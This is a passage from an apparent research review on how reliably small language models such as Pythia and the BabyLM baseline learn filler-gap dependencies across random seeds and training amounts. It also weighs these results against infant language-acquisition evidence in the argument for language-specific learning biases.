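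The split remained when the researchers measured loss, so it is not an artefact of counting answers as right or wrong. They confirmed it with Hartigan's dip test, which compares the observed scores with the closest distribution that has only one peak. They also found two peaks when they randomised the last layer of a pretrained language model and trained it again on news text and multiple-choice questions. The loss on the training data formed a single smooth peak, so two models can predict text about equally well and still differ in whether they have acquired a particular ability.

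These results come mainly from the ends of training runs, so they show that models vary in what they learn but don't establish whether they vary in when they learn it. The grammatical experiment also used artificial sentences and deliberately left out the questions that would show which rule is right. A natural corpus contains some of these questions, so models trained on one may differ less often in which rule they learn.

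But a corpus of 100 million words may contain almost no topicalization. If so, a model with one mechanism for all fillers and a model with a separate mechanism for wh-questions may predict the corpus about equally well. The random seed could then determine which kind of model a run produces. Transfer scores from different seeds would cluster around two values, and we could infer little about other runs from Desai and Nair's average transfer score of 7.0 at 100 million words. This is speculation, but one run provides no evidence against it.

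Detecting an outcome that occurs in only a minority of runs takes more runs than estimating an average. If one run in five fails to learn a mechanism, there is a 26% chance that six runs will all succeed, and it takes 14 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. Even ten successes in ten runs, as with the larger models on the copying task, are compatible with a failure rate of up to about a quarter.

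### What stays the same between runs

Other studies of the same Pythia runs emphasise their similarities. Specifying which properties are being compared resolves part of the disagreement. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) distinguishes five ways mechanisms in different models can correspond. The examples below apply them to filler-gap dependencies.

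| Kind of correspondence | Example of a claim |
|---|---|
| Functional | Every run has heads that carry information from the filler to the verb |
| Developmental | These heads appear after a similar amount of training |
| Positional | They are in the same layer, or at a similar relative depth |
| Relational | They receive information from the same kinds of heads and neurons |
| Configurational | They correspond to a similar region or structure in the space of weights or activations |

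Trott tested whether one of the simplest mechanisms, attention to the previous token, develops similarly and appears in similar positions across random seeds. The study covers four sizes of Pythia model, with nine seeds per size and 16 checkpoints per seed. At each checkpoint, Trott ran the model on sentences from ten stories and measured the average share of each head's attention that went to the previous token.

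In every run, a head specialising in the previous token appeared at around step 1,000. The curves of two runs of the same size had an average correlation of 0.99, compared with 0.95 for runs of different sizes. Larger models developed these heads slightly earlier and more strongly.

The location of the strongest head was less consistent. In the smallest model, which has six layers, it was in layer 3 in some runs and layer 4 in others. This makes sense because the heads within a layer are architecturally interchangeable.

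Rivière and Trott found the same pattern for a more specific behaviour, how Pythia models distinguish the senses of ambiguous words such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". They compared the models' representations with people's judgments of how related the meanings are. In all nine seeds of the smallest model, the largest changes in attention from "lamb" to the word before it came between steps 1,000 and 2,000. The head that attended most to that word was in layer 3 in about half of the runs and in layer 4 in the rest.

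This confirmation is only partly independent. In these sentences the informative word comes immediately before the ambiguous one, so a head that always attends to the previous token would seem to specialize in ambiguous words. One of the two heads that Rivière and Trott identified in the original run behaved much like this. When they put "sort of" between the two words, the head attended mainly to "of".

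Neither study establishes that heads in different seeds serve the same function. Trott acknowledges measuring only attention. Rivière and Trott found that disabling certain heads in the original run of the smallest model impaired its performance considerably more than disabling others in the same layer, but they did not repeat this test with the other seeds.

The spacing of the checkpoints also limits how precisely the regular timing can be measured. Steps 512 and 1,000 are a billion tokens apart, which is nearly two thirds of the BabyLM baseline's entire training. Two runs could form the same head several hundred million tokens apart and still have almost identical curves. That difference would span several epochs on the BabyLM schedule.

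All these runs also share a training recipe. Pythia's learning rate rises during warm-up and peaks shortly before step 2,000. This shared schedule may partly explain why some changes occur at the same time in every run. Van der Wal and colleagues found that Pythia's representations changed at a rate that roughly followed the learning rate. Models trained with another schedule could be just as consistent across seeds but develop at a different time.

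### Stable averages and outlying runs

The fifty runs in *PolyPythias* give the broadest evidence of stability. Van der Wal and colleagues tested them on multiple-choice benchmarks and trained probes for seven kinds of information, including parts of speech and grammatical relations. Models of the same size followed similar curves across runs. Linguistic information began to appear around step 1,000 and had mostly levelled off by step 10,000.

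The researchers counted a run as an outlier if its final accuracy was more than two standard deviations from the average for its model size. Only two of the fifty runs were outliers, and both were among the ten runs of the largest model, which has 410 million weights. These runs, seeds 3 and 4, also had sudden spikes in their loss. A researcher who studied only one of them would have got an unusual picture of how a model of that size develops. They are also the two runs in which Yao and colleagues found setbacks in the agreement circuits.

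Van der Wal and colleagues also looked for training phases in the weights. They summarised each checkpoint with statistics such as the average size and variance of the weights, then fitted a hidden Markov model, which assigns each checkpoint to one of a few states. The table gives the average step at which runs moved from one state to the next, with the spread between runs.

| Model size | First change | Second change | Third change | Fourth change |
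|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 5,000 ± 700 | 38,000 ± 3,500 | 72,000 ± 2,200 | 108,000 ± 2,700 |
| 31M | 7,000 ± 700 | 42,000 ± 2,600 | 69,000 ± 2,100 | 104,000 ± 2,000 |
| 70M | 6,000 ± 600 | 28,000 ± 3,100 | 58,000 ± 3,300 | 94,000 ± 2,500 |
| 160M | 2,000 ± 0 | 18,000 ± 800 | 61,000 ± 1,500 | 100,000 ± 1,600 |
| 410M | 18,000 ± 22,600 | 35,000 ± 24,100 | 73,000 ± 20,900 | 114,000 ± 4,900 |

In the four smaller sizes, the runs change state at nearly the same time. The timing varies far more among runs of the largest model. The paper attributes this partly to the two outliers, but the table's averages already exclude them, according to its note. If the note is right, timing varies a lot even among runs that end with normal accuracy. The states describe the weights as a whole and don't correspond to particular mechanisms.

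Runs with similar accuracy can still give different answers. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement between runs with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two runs agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree. On the benchmarks they highlight, kappa settled at around 0.5. With four equally likely options, two runs with that kappa would choose the same answer about 62% of the time. Some of the disagreement probably comes from small models guessing on questions they cannot answer.

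### Runs that grow apart while they improve

Kappa compares only the chosen answers. For a more sensitive comparison, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the full set of probabilities that two runs assign to the next token. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

divergence = sum over all tokens of p × log(p / q)

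Here p is the probability one run assigns to a token, and q is the probability the other run assigns to it. The divergence is zero if the runs make identical predictions. If one run assigns 50% to each of two words and the other assigns them 90% and 10%, the divergence is 0.5 × log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × log(0.5/0.1), or 0.51 in natural logarithms.

On average across five seeds of each Pythia size, the differences between runs change in four phases. Until about step 16, all runs give every token a similar probability. Between steps 16 and 256, they become more alike as they learn how common each token is. Between steps 256 and 2,000, they diverge sharply as they begin to use context. After that, runs of the larger models slowly become more alike again, while runs of the smallest models end up about as different from each other as they were at the start.

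The loss fell almost continuously throughout, so in the third phase each run was getting better at predicting text while becoming less like the others. A smooth, reproducible loss curve is poor evidence that the runs are learning the same things in the same order. The researchers found a broadly similar pattern in the models' preferences on BLiMP.

The BabyLM baseline is hard to place in one of these phases. Counted in tokens, the end of its first epoch corresponds to around step 76 in Pythia, when runs are becoming more alike. But the baseline has made about 19,500 updates by then, which would place it well into Pythia's last phase. Fehlauer and colleagues also warn that learning-rate warm-up may have affected the early phases. Only more runs of the baseline could show which phase it is in.

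By the end of training, runs also agreed more on common words and on function words, such as pronouns and prepositions, than on rare words, nouns and verbs. This is mildly encouraging for filler-gap research, since Desai and Nair measure predictions of a pronoun and a punctuation mark, both of which are common. But these results are averaged over all contexts, so runs that agree on how likely "him" is in general may still disagree about it after "Who did the teacher like".

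### Which findings should carry over to new runs

The studies examine different things, so they conflict less than their titles suggest. Pythia runs are most alike in broad averages and in simple mechanisms that help with almost every sentence, such as attention to the previous token. They are less alike in where a mechanism is located and in their answers to individual questions. They differ most in abilities that the training text rarely requires or that a model can learn from it in more than one way.

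Results for filler-gap dependencies probably vary moderately between seeds. Wh-questions are common enough that most BabyLM runs should develop some effect of a filler, and the growth in ODDS is so large that it is unlikely to be peculiar to one run. The exposure at which the effect reaches 3 or 8 is less certain, as is the layer with the largest effect. Transfer between constructions is the finding most in need of replication, because it depends on how a model generalises to a construction it has hardly seen. The direction of the asymmetry is the least secure result, because the difference is modest, Desai and Nair did not predict it, and it may not last through later training.

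A replication should vary both the starting weights and the order of the text, and report which of the two each seed controls. It should also repeat DAS on every model with several intervention seeds, and choose the best layer for each model using sentences that aren't in the final test. Suppose the mechanism is in layer 3 in half the runs and layer 4 in the rest. Researchers who decided in advance to test only layer 3 would wrongly conclude that half the models lacked the mechanism.

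The results should include each run's curve and the variance between runs and between fits. For the date of emergence, they should give the range across runs and the number of runs that never reached the threshold. Leaving those runs out would make the average date too early. Researchers can calculate a confidence interval by repeatedly drawing whole runs at random, with replacement, and recomputing the average each time. Drawing individual measurements instead would treat six fits of one model as six models.

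Researchers should also decide which unstable runs count as failed before looking at the filler-gap results, for example those with a loss spike above a certain size, and report the averages with and without them. Otherwise they might discard a model simply because it had not learned the mechanism.

Ten runs would be a reasonable start, although they would have about a one-in-three chance of missing an outcome that occurs in one run out of ten. Baherwani and colleagues caution against drawing firm conclusions from a comparison with only four seeds because timing varied so much between seeds. Ten complete runs of a BabyLM-size model would take modest compute, processing about 16 billion tokens in total, roughly a twentieth of what a single Pythia model processes.

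## Training time, amount of data and the comparison with children

Desai and Nair compare the BabyLM baseline's checkpoint at 10 million words with a child between two and five who has heard roughly that many words. They find only weak filler-gap effects at this checkpoint and conclude that the model needs far more input than children do. But the checkpoint is only 1% of the way through a training run of 1 billion words. A model that finished training on 10 million words might have a much stronger mechanism.

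### Exposure and dataset size as rival explanations

The table compares two checkpoints of the Strict baseline with finished models from both BabyLM tracks. The update counts are based on assumed values of 1.6 tokens per word and 8,192 tokens per step.

| Model | Distinct text (million words) | Exposure (million words) | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict, 10-million checkpoint | 10 | 10 | 2,000 |
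| Strict-Small, finished | 10 | 100 | 20,000 |
| Strict, 100-million checkpoint | 100 | 100 | 20,000 |
| Strict, finished | 100 | 1,000 | 195,000 |

The Strict checkpoint at 10 million words and the finished Strict-Small model were trained on the same amount of distinct text, but the finished model was trained on its text ten times over and completed its learning-rate schedule. Training usually ends with a low learning rate, which lets the weights settle, while an early checkpoint is saved when the updates are still large.

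Desai and Nair tested only the Strict model. Testing the finished Strict-Small model as well could help show whether a weak filler-gap mechanism results from too little training or too little distinct text. If the Strict-Small model had a strong mechanism, the early Strict checkpoint's mechanism must be weak because of too little training. If the Strict-Small model had a weak mechanism but the Strict checkpoint at 100 million words had a strong one, the Strict-Small model's weakness would be due to too little distinct text, since both had been trained on the same total number of words, counting repeats.

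Up to 100 million words, their curve can't distinguish the effect of more training from the effect of more distinct text, because both increase together during the first epoch. After that the text repeats, so any further improvement must come from more training. The improvement they describe up to about 500 million words is therefore evidence that the amount of training matters.

The behavioural tests by Chang and colleagues suggest that the amount of text also matters, since their baseline trained on 100 million words learned more of the dependency than the one trained on 10 million.

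### How much text specialised attention heads need

In *Attention Head Specialization*, Catteau, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026) varied the amount of text by training small BERT models on fixed sets of 1,000 to 60,000 sequences, each 128 tokens long. The models had four layers of eight attention heads. The largest set held about 7.7 million tokens, less text than the 10-million-word BabyLM corpus. For each set size, they used five pretraining seeds, which changed the starting weights, the order of the batches and which units were randomly switched off during training.

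Every run lasted 10,000 steps of 256 sequences, or about 43 passes through the largest training set and 2,560 through the smallest. The learning rate followed the same schedule in every run and fell by only about 1% after warm-up. The researchers hid the same words on every pass so that each pass repeated the same prediction problems. For each run, they kept the checkpoint that best predicted held-out text.

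They then measured syntactic attention structure, the degree to which attention heads specialise in grammatical relations, much as Chen and colleagues had, using 1,000 annotated sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*. The score rose sharply over a limited range of dataset sizes, and results varied more between seeds near that range. The four most common grammatical relations appeared at about the same dataset size. Models trained on small datasets began to memorise their training text early and never developed the structure.

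In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, the structure appeared after about 2.6 billion tokens of exposure. The runs by Catteau and colleagues needed at most 330 million tokens of exposure and fewer than 8 million tokens of distinct text. The models and training settings differed, so the ratio between the two exposure figures means little. Still, a mechanism's late appearance in a long run is poor evidence of how much distinct text it requires.

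Specialised heads still appeared when the researchers changed the learning rate, but the dataset size at which they appeared depended partly on that rate. The researchers attribute this to early stopping, which selects among the solutions that a particular training process reaches.

They analysed a much simpler network mathematically to separate limits of data from limits of optimisation. Each sequence consists of a few tokens, each a list of D random numbers. One token also contains a signal, which the attention heads have to find. In one version, part of the signal is the same in every sequence, while another part randomly changes sign. A head tuned to the positive sign will miss the negative one, so the network can use the changing part only if different heads specialise in different signs.

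Catteau and colleagues calculated the best weights for a given amount of data, without following a training run. They measured data as α, the number of sequences divided by D. Below a critical α, even the best weights contain no specialised heads, so longer training or a better optimiser cannot help. Above it, the heads specialise. When the signal has several parts of different strengths, the heads capture the strongest with the least data, and each weaker part requires more.

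A second version, in which every part of the signal varies around zero, shows how this limit relates to training time. Let m be the alignment between the heads and the signal, which starts near zero. Let λ be the strength of a penalty on large weights, and let C measure how quickly the average error falls as the heads begin to align. For small m and a strong penalty, the training objective changes by approximately:

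change in objective = ½ (λ − αC) m²

If αC is less than λ, aligning with the signal makes the objective worse, so the best weights ignore the signal. Specialisation therefore begins at α = λ / C. During training on a continuous supply of new data, without the penalty, the alignment instead grows exponentially, and the time it takes to reach a small value m* is:

time = (1 / C) × log(m* / starting m)

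Suppose C is 0.5 and λ is 3. The network needs 6 sequences per dimension, however long it trains. If the alignment starts at 0.001, it takes 9.2 units of time to reach 0.1. Starting at 0.01 would halve the time to 4.6 but leave the data requirement at 6. A higher C, meaning a signal that is easier to detect, would reduce both the time and the data requirement.

The analysis relies on a method from statistical physics that nobody has proved valid for this network, although simulations agreed with its predictions. The analysis does not show which limit applied to the BabyLM baseline at 10 million words, but it does show that either limit can produce a sudden change at about the same point in a single pass through new text, such as the first BabyLM epoch.

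### The argument for language-specific biases

Desai and Nair use the late emergence of the filler-gap mechanism to argue that models of language acquisition need language-specific biases. A bias here is anything that makes a learner favour some generalisations over others that fit the same data. Their argument has five premises:

1. Infants represent filler-gap dependencies by 18 months.
2. By that age, they have heard at most about 10 million words.
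3. A checkpoint with the same exposure is a fair counterpart to an infant.
4. DAS would detect a strong filler-gap mechanism at that checkpoint if there were one.
5. Strong effects appear only at around 50 million words.

### What 18-month-olds know

The evidence for the first premise comes from *Eighteen-month-old infants represent nonlocal syntactic dependencies* (Perkins and Lidz, 2021). Infants heard recorded sentences while watching a video of rotating shapes, and the researchers measured the infants' interest by how long they looked at the screen. One group heard questions such as "Which dog should the cat hug?" and the ungrammatical "Which dog should the cat hug him?" The other heard statements such as "A dog! The cat should hug him" and the ungrammatical "A dog! The cat should hug."

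At 18 months, both groups of infants preferred the grammatical sentences. Those who heard statements looked for 17.2 seconds longer in total during sentences with an object, and those who heard questions looked for 9.4 seconds longer during sentences without one. Infants of 14, 15 and 17 months showed no significant preference.

Each group had only 16 infants, and the preference in questions was only narrowly significant (p < .04). Still, a general preference for longer or more familiar sentences cannot easily explain the reversal between questions and statements. The reversal suggests that 18-month-olds treat "which dog" as filling the role of the missing object.

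But this is less than Desai and Nair looked for in the model. Perkins and Lidz point out that their results do not show whether infants represent the hierarchical structure of the sentence, or whether they know where gaps are not allowed. They also tested only questions, so an infant could pass with a mechanism that works for wh-questions alone, whereas a shared mechanism in the model also has to work for topicalization. The closest evidence on that point is a corpus study, cited by Desai and Nair, that found topicalization in children's speech at around age two.

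The claim that the model is slower than children depends heavily on the result for 18-month-olds. The argument is considerably weaker if it relies instead on children's robust knowledge of filler-gap dependencies at three to five. Yang and colleagues cite estimates that put a child's total input by age five between 6 and 60 million words. On the highest estimate, a five-year-old has heard more than the 50 million words at which the model's effects become strong.

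### How much language infants have heard

By the BabyLM organisers' estimate of 2 to 7 million words a year, a child hears 3 to 10.5 million words by 18 months. The wider range that Yang and colleagues cite gives roughly 2 to 18 million, if children hear language at a constant rate. All these figures are well below 50 million, so uncertainty about the total does not overturn the second premise.

Word counts may still understate what infants hear, because speech to children is full of questions. In *What Exactly do Children Receive in Language Acquisition?*, Zhou, Dai and colleagues (2026) built a program that finds wh-questions and relative clauses, and ran it on 57 collections of transcribed conversations with children. They kept the 2.8 million of 3.2 million utterances that had enough information about age. Main-clause questions were about ten times as common as embedded questions or relative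 clauses. Wh-questions about objects, the kind used in the filler-gap experiments, were more common than those about subjects.

The program was checked against 56,461 utterances that other researchers had annotated by hand. About one in 13 was an object question. Only about 29% of the words in the BabyLM baseline's training data come from speech to children, so the data may contain fewer object questions per word than the speech an infant hears.

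The difference in content could explain part of the gap between model and child, but probably not all of it. As a rough calculation, if infants heard only child-directed speech and the BabyLM corpus contained no wh-questions outside its child-directed portion, the 50-million-word checkpoint would correspond to 14.5 million words of child-directed speech. That is still above the organisers' range for an 18-month-old, though within the wider range. Both assumptions are extreme, since infants also overhear other conversations and film subtitles contain plenty of questions.

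Raw counts also overstate the useful evidence. The program counts "What's your name?" as an object question, but a learner can memorise that phrase without learning anything about verbs that lack their objects. Memorisation also makes it hard to judge what children know from what they say. One child, Laura, produced her first filler-gap sentence in the transcripts at 17 months, but it could have been a memorised phrase.

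Children also differ in what they hear. Feng and Frank (2026), in *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models*, used transcripts of recordings from cameras that children wore at home. For each of 16 children, they took three samples of 100,000 words and trained three small models on each sample with different random seeds, for a total of 144 models. Each model predicted new text from its own child's transcripts better than text from another child's, by an average of 0.77 bits per word.

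About 95% of this advantage came from words the model had never seen in training, including names and household terms. These words made up only 6% of the test text. Scores on grammatical minimal pairs differed little between children. Mixing text from more children improved prediction of the children's pooled language when the total stayed at 100,000 words, but it did not clearly improve grammar.

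These results suggest that a pooled corpus is a reasonable substitute for one child's input for studying grammar. The evidence is limited because models trained on so little text have learned too little grammar for it to vary much. The type of text can make a large difference. With 800,000 to 3.2 million words of training text, models trained on the home recordings scored about 32 percentage points higher on negative polarity items than models trained on artificial dialogue written for two-year-olds. The artificial dialogue gave better results on several other patterns.

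Yang and colleagues conclude that child-oriented text was better than Wikipedia for learning yes/no questions, but in their own results, transformers trained on Wikipedia were 4.6 to 8.5 percentage points more accurate on these questions at all four dataset sizes.

### Whether an early checkpoint is a fair counterpart

The third premise is the weakest of the five. Exposure measures how much language a learner receives, but not how much the learner learns from each sentence. A small update to the weights is only one way to learn from a sentence, and there is no reason to assume that an infant learns so little from hearing it once.

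Feng and Frank found that better training settings roughly halved the amount of text GPT-2-style models needed to overtake a 5-gram model, which predicts each word from the previous four. With 20 passes through the home recordings, the neural models needed between 800,000 and 1.6 million words. Feng and Frank then searched for better settings. In 14 of 20 cases, the best settings combined stronger safeguards against memorisation with 40 passes, and the original settings were never the best. With tuned settings, the neural models overtook the 5-gram model between 400,000 and 800,000 words. This result concerns word prediction in general, so the reduction for filler-gap dependencies could be larger or smaller.

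Models trained to completion on limited text also lag behind children, which is the best reply to this objection. Yang and colleagues trained separate models on 10, 30, 50 and 100 million words, stopping when predictions on held-out text no longer improved. They used a smaller network for the smallest corpus because it predicted held-out text better. The warm-up alone lasted 4,000 steps, about twice as many as the BabyLM baseline has completed by 10 million words, though batch sizes may have differed.

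The table gives the transformers' average accuracy alongside results from earlier studies of children. Guessing would score 50%. Reflexives are words such as "herself", which must refer to the girl in "The boy said the girl likes herself".

| Pattern | 10M words | 50M words | 100M words | Younger children | Older children |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Islands | 67.9% | 76.2% | 81.5% | 67% at age 3 (adjunct clauses) | 78% at age 4 (adjunct clauses) |
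| Yes/no questions | 55.0% | 54.1% | 51.9% | 38% at about 3 to 4½ | 80% at about 4½ to 6 |
| Reflexives | 53.4% | 62.1% | 73.1% | 57.5% at 4 to 4½ | 89.4% at 6 to 6½ |

A corpus of 50 million words is near the upper end of what a five-year-old might have heard. The models trained on it were far less accurate than older children on questions and reflexives. More text helped with reflexives but not with questions. The children produced sentences or acted them out, so only the overall trends can be compared with the models' results, not the percentages.

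A lack of direct examples does not seem to be the cause. Yang and colleagues also trained models on data without the sentences that most clearly show each rule, such as correctly formed questions containing a relative clause. Removing these sentences made no consistent difference.

These results are good evidence that unfinished training does not fully explain the gap between standard transformers and children. They do not establish this for the filler-gap mechanism, because none of the tests measured the basic dependency or examined the models' internals. The models are public, so researchers could run DAS on them to find out how the mechanism differs after training on 10 million and 50 million words.

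Infants learn from speech, sight and social contact, while the BabyLM model learns only from text. But Yang and colleagues note that blind children also acquire language, so sight cannot be essential. Text also makes part of the task easier, because the words are already separated, while an infant has to find them in a continuous stream of sound.

### Whether the measurement supports a late date

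Desai and Nair could have missed a mechanism at the early checkpoints because they chose the DAS settings at 100 million words. However, DAS is generally more likely to exaggerate an effect than to miss one, so a low score is still evidence against a strong mechanism. The larger problem is that nobody knows what ODDS value would correspond to an 18-month-old's knowledge. Desai and Nair expected a human-like learner to show moderate effects before 10 million words and strong effects at 10 million, but the infant experiment provides no basis for those levels.

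A behavioural comparison would avoid this problem. Perkins and Lidz used the same four sentence types as the wh-licensing test, with or without a filler and with or without an object. Researchers could give the model similar sentences at every checkpoint and see when its preferences reverse as the infants' did.

The figure of 50 million words is also uncertain because it depends on a borrowed threshold and a single pretraining run. The independent result from Chang and colleagues supports a more cautious version of the fifth premise. Their baseline model, trained on 10 million words, showed no significant wh-licensing in any construction, so weak learning at this scale is not limited to one run or to DAS.

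### From one model's needs to innate biases

Even if all five premises were true, they would show only that one GPT-2 model, trained in one way, needs more input than infants do. To conclude that people have innate linguistic biases, one would also have to show that other general-purpose learners would fail, that what they lack is specific to language, and that infants have it without learning it. Desai and Nair argue for biases specific to language, but these need not be innate for their argument to hold.

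The claim that other general-purpose learners would fail is an extrapolation from current models. According to Desai and Nair, Wilcox and colleagues (2024) regard language models as weakly biased learners and found that the models acquire filler-gap dependencies and many island constraints. Wilcox and colleagues conclude that learning these patterns does not require language-specific knowledge. If a model needs an adolescent's amount of input, that weakens the comparison with infants but does not refute the claim that the patterns can in principle be learned without such knowledge.

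*How Linguistics Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Language Models* (2025), by Richard Futrell and Kyle Mahowald, rejects both the view that language models are irrelevant to human learning and the view that their success makes linguistic theory unnecessary. *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published the article with 25 commentaries. In one, *LLMs are not children*, Lidz and Howitt object that the models' limited success explains the course of children's acquisition less well than formal linguistic theory does.

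In their response, *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, Futrell and Mahowald (2026) criticise the assumption that research on language models has already reached its limit. That criticism applies here, since tuning alone halved the amount of text that Feng and Frank's models needed to overtake a 5-gram model. Better models may be possible, but someone would have to build a general-purpose learner that matches an infant to show that it can be done.

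Yang and colleagues tested whether adding biases closes the gap. They trained small transformers on 10 million words with three kinds of bias, using three seeds for each:

- One group first trained for 2,000 steps on sequences of matching brackets, which encourages a model to track nested structure.
- Another learned to attend to words according to their distance in a grammatical analysis of the sentence.
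- A third began with a preference for nearby words, to imitate a young child's limited memory. The penalty on attending to a word was its distance multiplied by 0.6 to the power of the epoch number. For a word ten positions back, this falls from 6 when the power is 1 to 0.06 when it is 10.

The grammatical bias gave the best results on broad tests such as BLiMP. The biases made much less difference on the four patterns chosen to test arguments about innateness. The grammatical bias helped with questions and reflexives but not islands. Brackets combined with the memory limit did help with islands. No bias made the models learn as efficiently as children.

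These experiments weaken the inference, because a language-specific bias does not always fix slow learning, and a general limit on memory can help a model learn a grammatical pattern. But the researchers tried only one version of each bias, and a different version of the grammatical bias might work better. Feng and Frank mention stronger biases, along with social and sensory information, as possible reasons why children generalise from so little, but they tested none of these.

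A linguistic bias might, for example, supply a single mechanism for all filler-gap constructions. Zhou and colleagues tested whether models develop such a mechanism without that bias. They took about 2 million tokens of adult speech from the child-directed part of the 10-million-word BabyLM corpus and made three versions, one without main-clause questions, one without embedded questions and one without relative clauses. They trained 15 models on each version and compared them with models trained on the same speech with random sentences of the same length removed instead.

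In models with the Llama architecture, removing a construction from the training data harmed performance mainly on that construction, which suggests that the models learned each one separately. In models with the GPT-2 architecture, this held for main-clause questions and relative clauses, but removing embedded questions had no significant effect. Zhou and colleagues suggest that these models may have generalised from main-clause questions, which are much more common. They describe the experiment as preliminary, and the models were very large for the amount of training text.

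Piecemeal learning would be evidence that a model lacks a human bias only if children learn differently. Some researchers think that children start with an abstract dependency, while others think that they first learn patterns tied to particular words and constructions and generalise later. If the second account is right, a model that starts with separate mechanisms resembles a child at an early stage of learning.

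A bias specific to language may be innate or learned. Perkins and Lidz suggest how infants might learn one. Infants first learn that verbs such as "hug" need an object and that the object normally follows the verb. When the object is missing, they search the rest of the sentence and discover that words such as "which" and "what" signal an object that appears elsewhere. A computational model in Perkins's 2019 dissertation showed that infants could feasibly learn this way. By 18 months, an infant could therefore have a strong expectation about missing objects, partly because of earlier learning.

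Perkins and Lidz say their findings do not show whether the capacity for such dependencies is present from the start or develops through experience. Research on language models alone can't settle this either. A general-purpose model that learned as quickly as an infant would show that innate linguistic biases are unnecessary, but people might still have them.

A more direct test of whether a linguistic bias is needed would compare three models that differ only in their biases. One would have a bias towards linking verbs to missing objects, one would have a general bias such as limited memory, and one would have no added bias. Researchers would train several seeds of each to completion on 3 to 10 million words of speech to children, then test them on the sentences used to test the infants. If only the model with the linguistic bias reproduced the infants' pattern, even after careful tuning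 of the other two, the case for language-specific biases would be much stronger.
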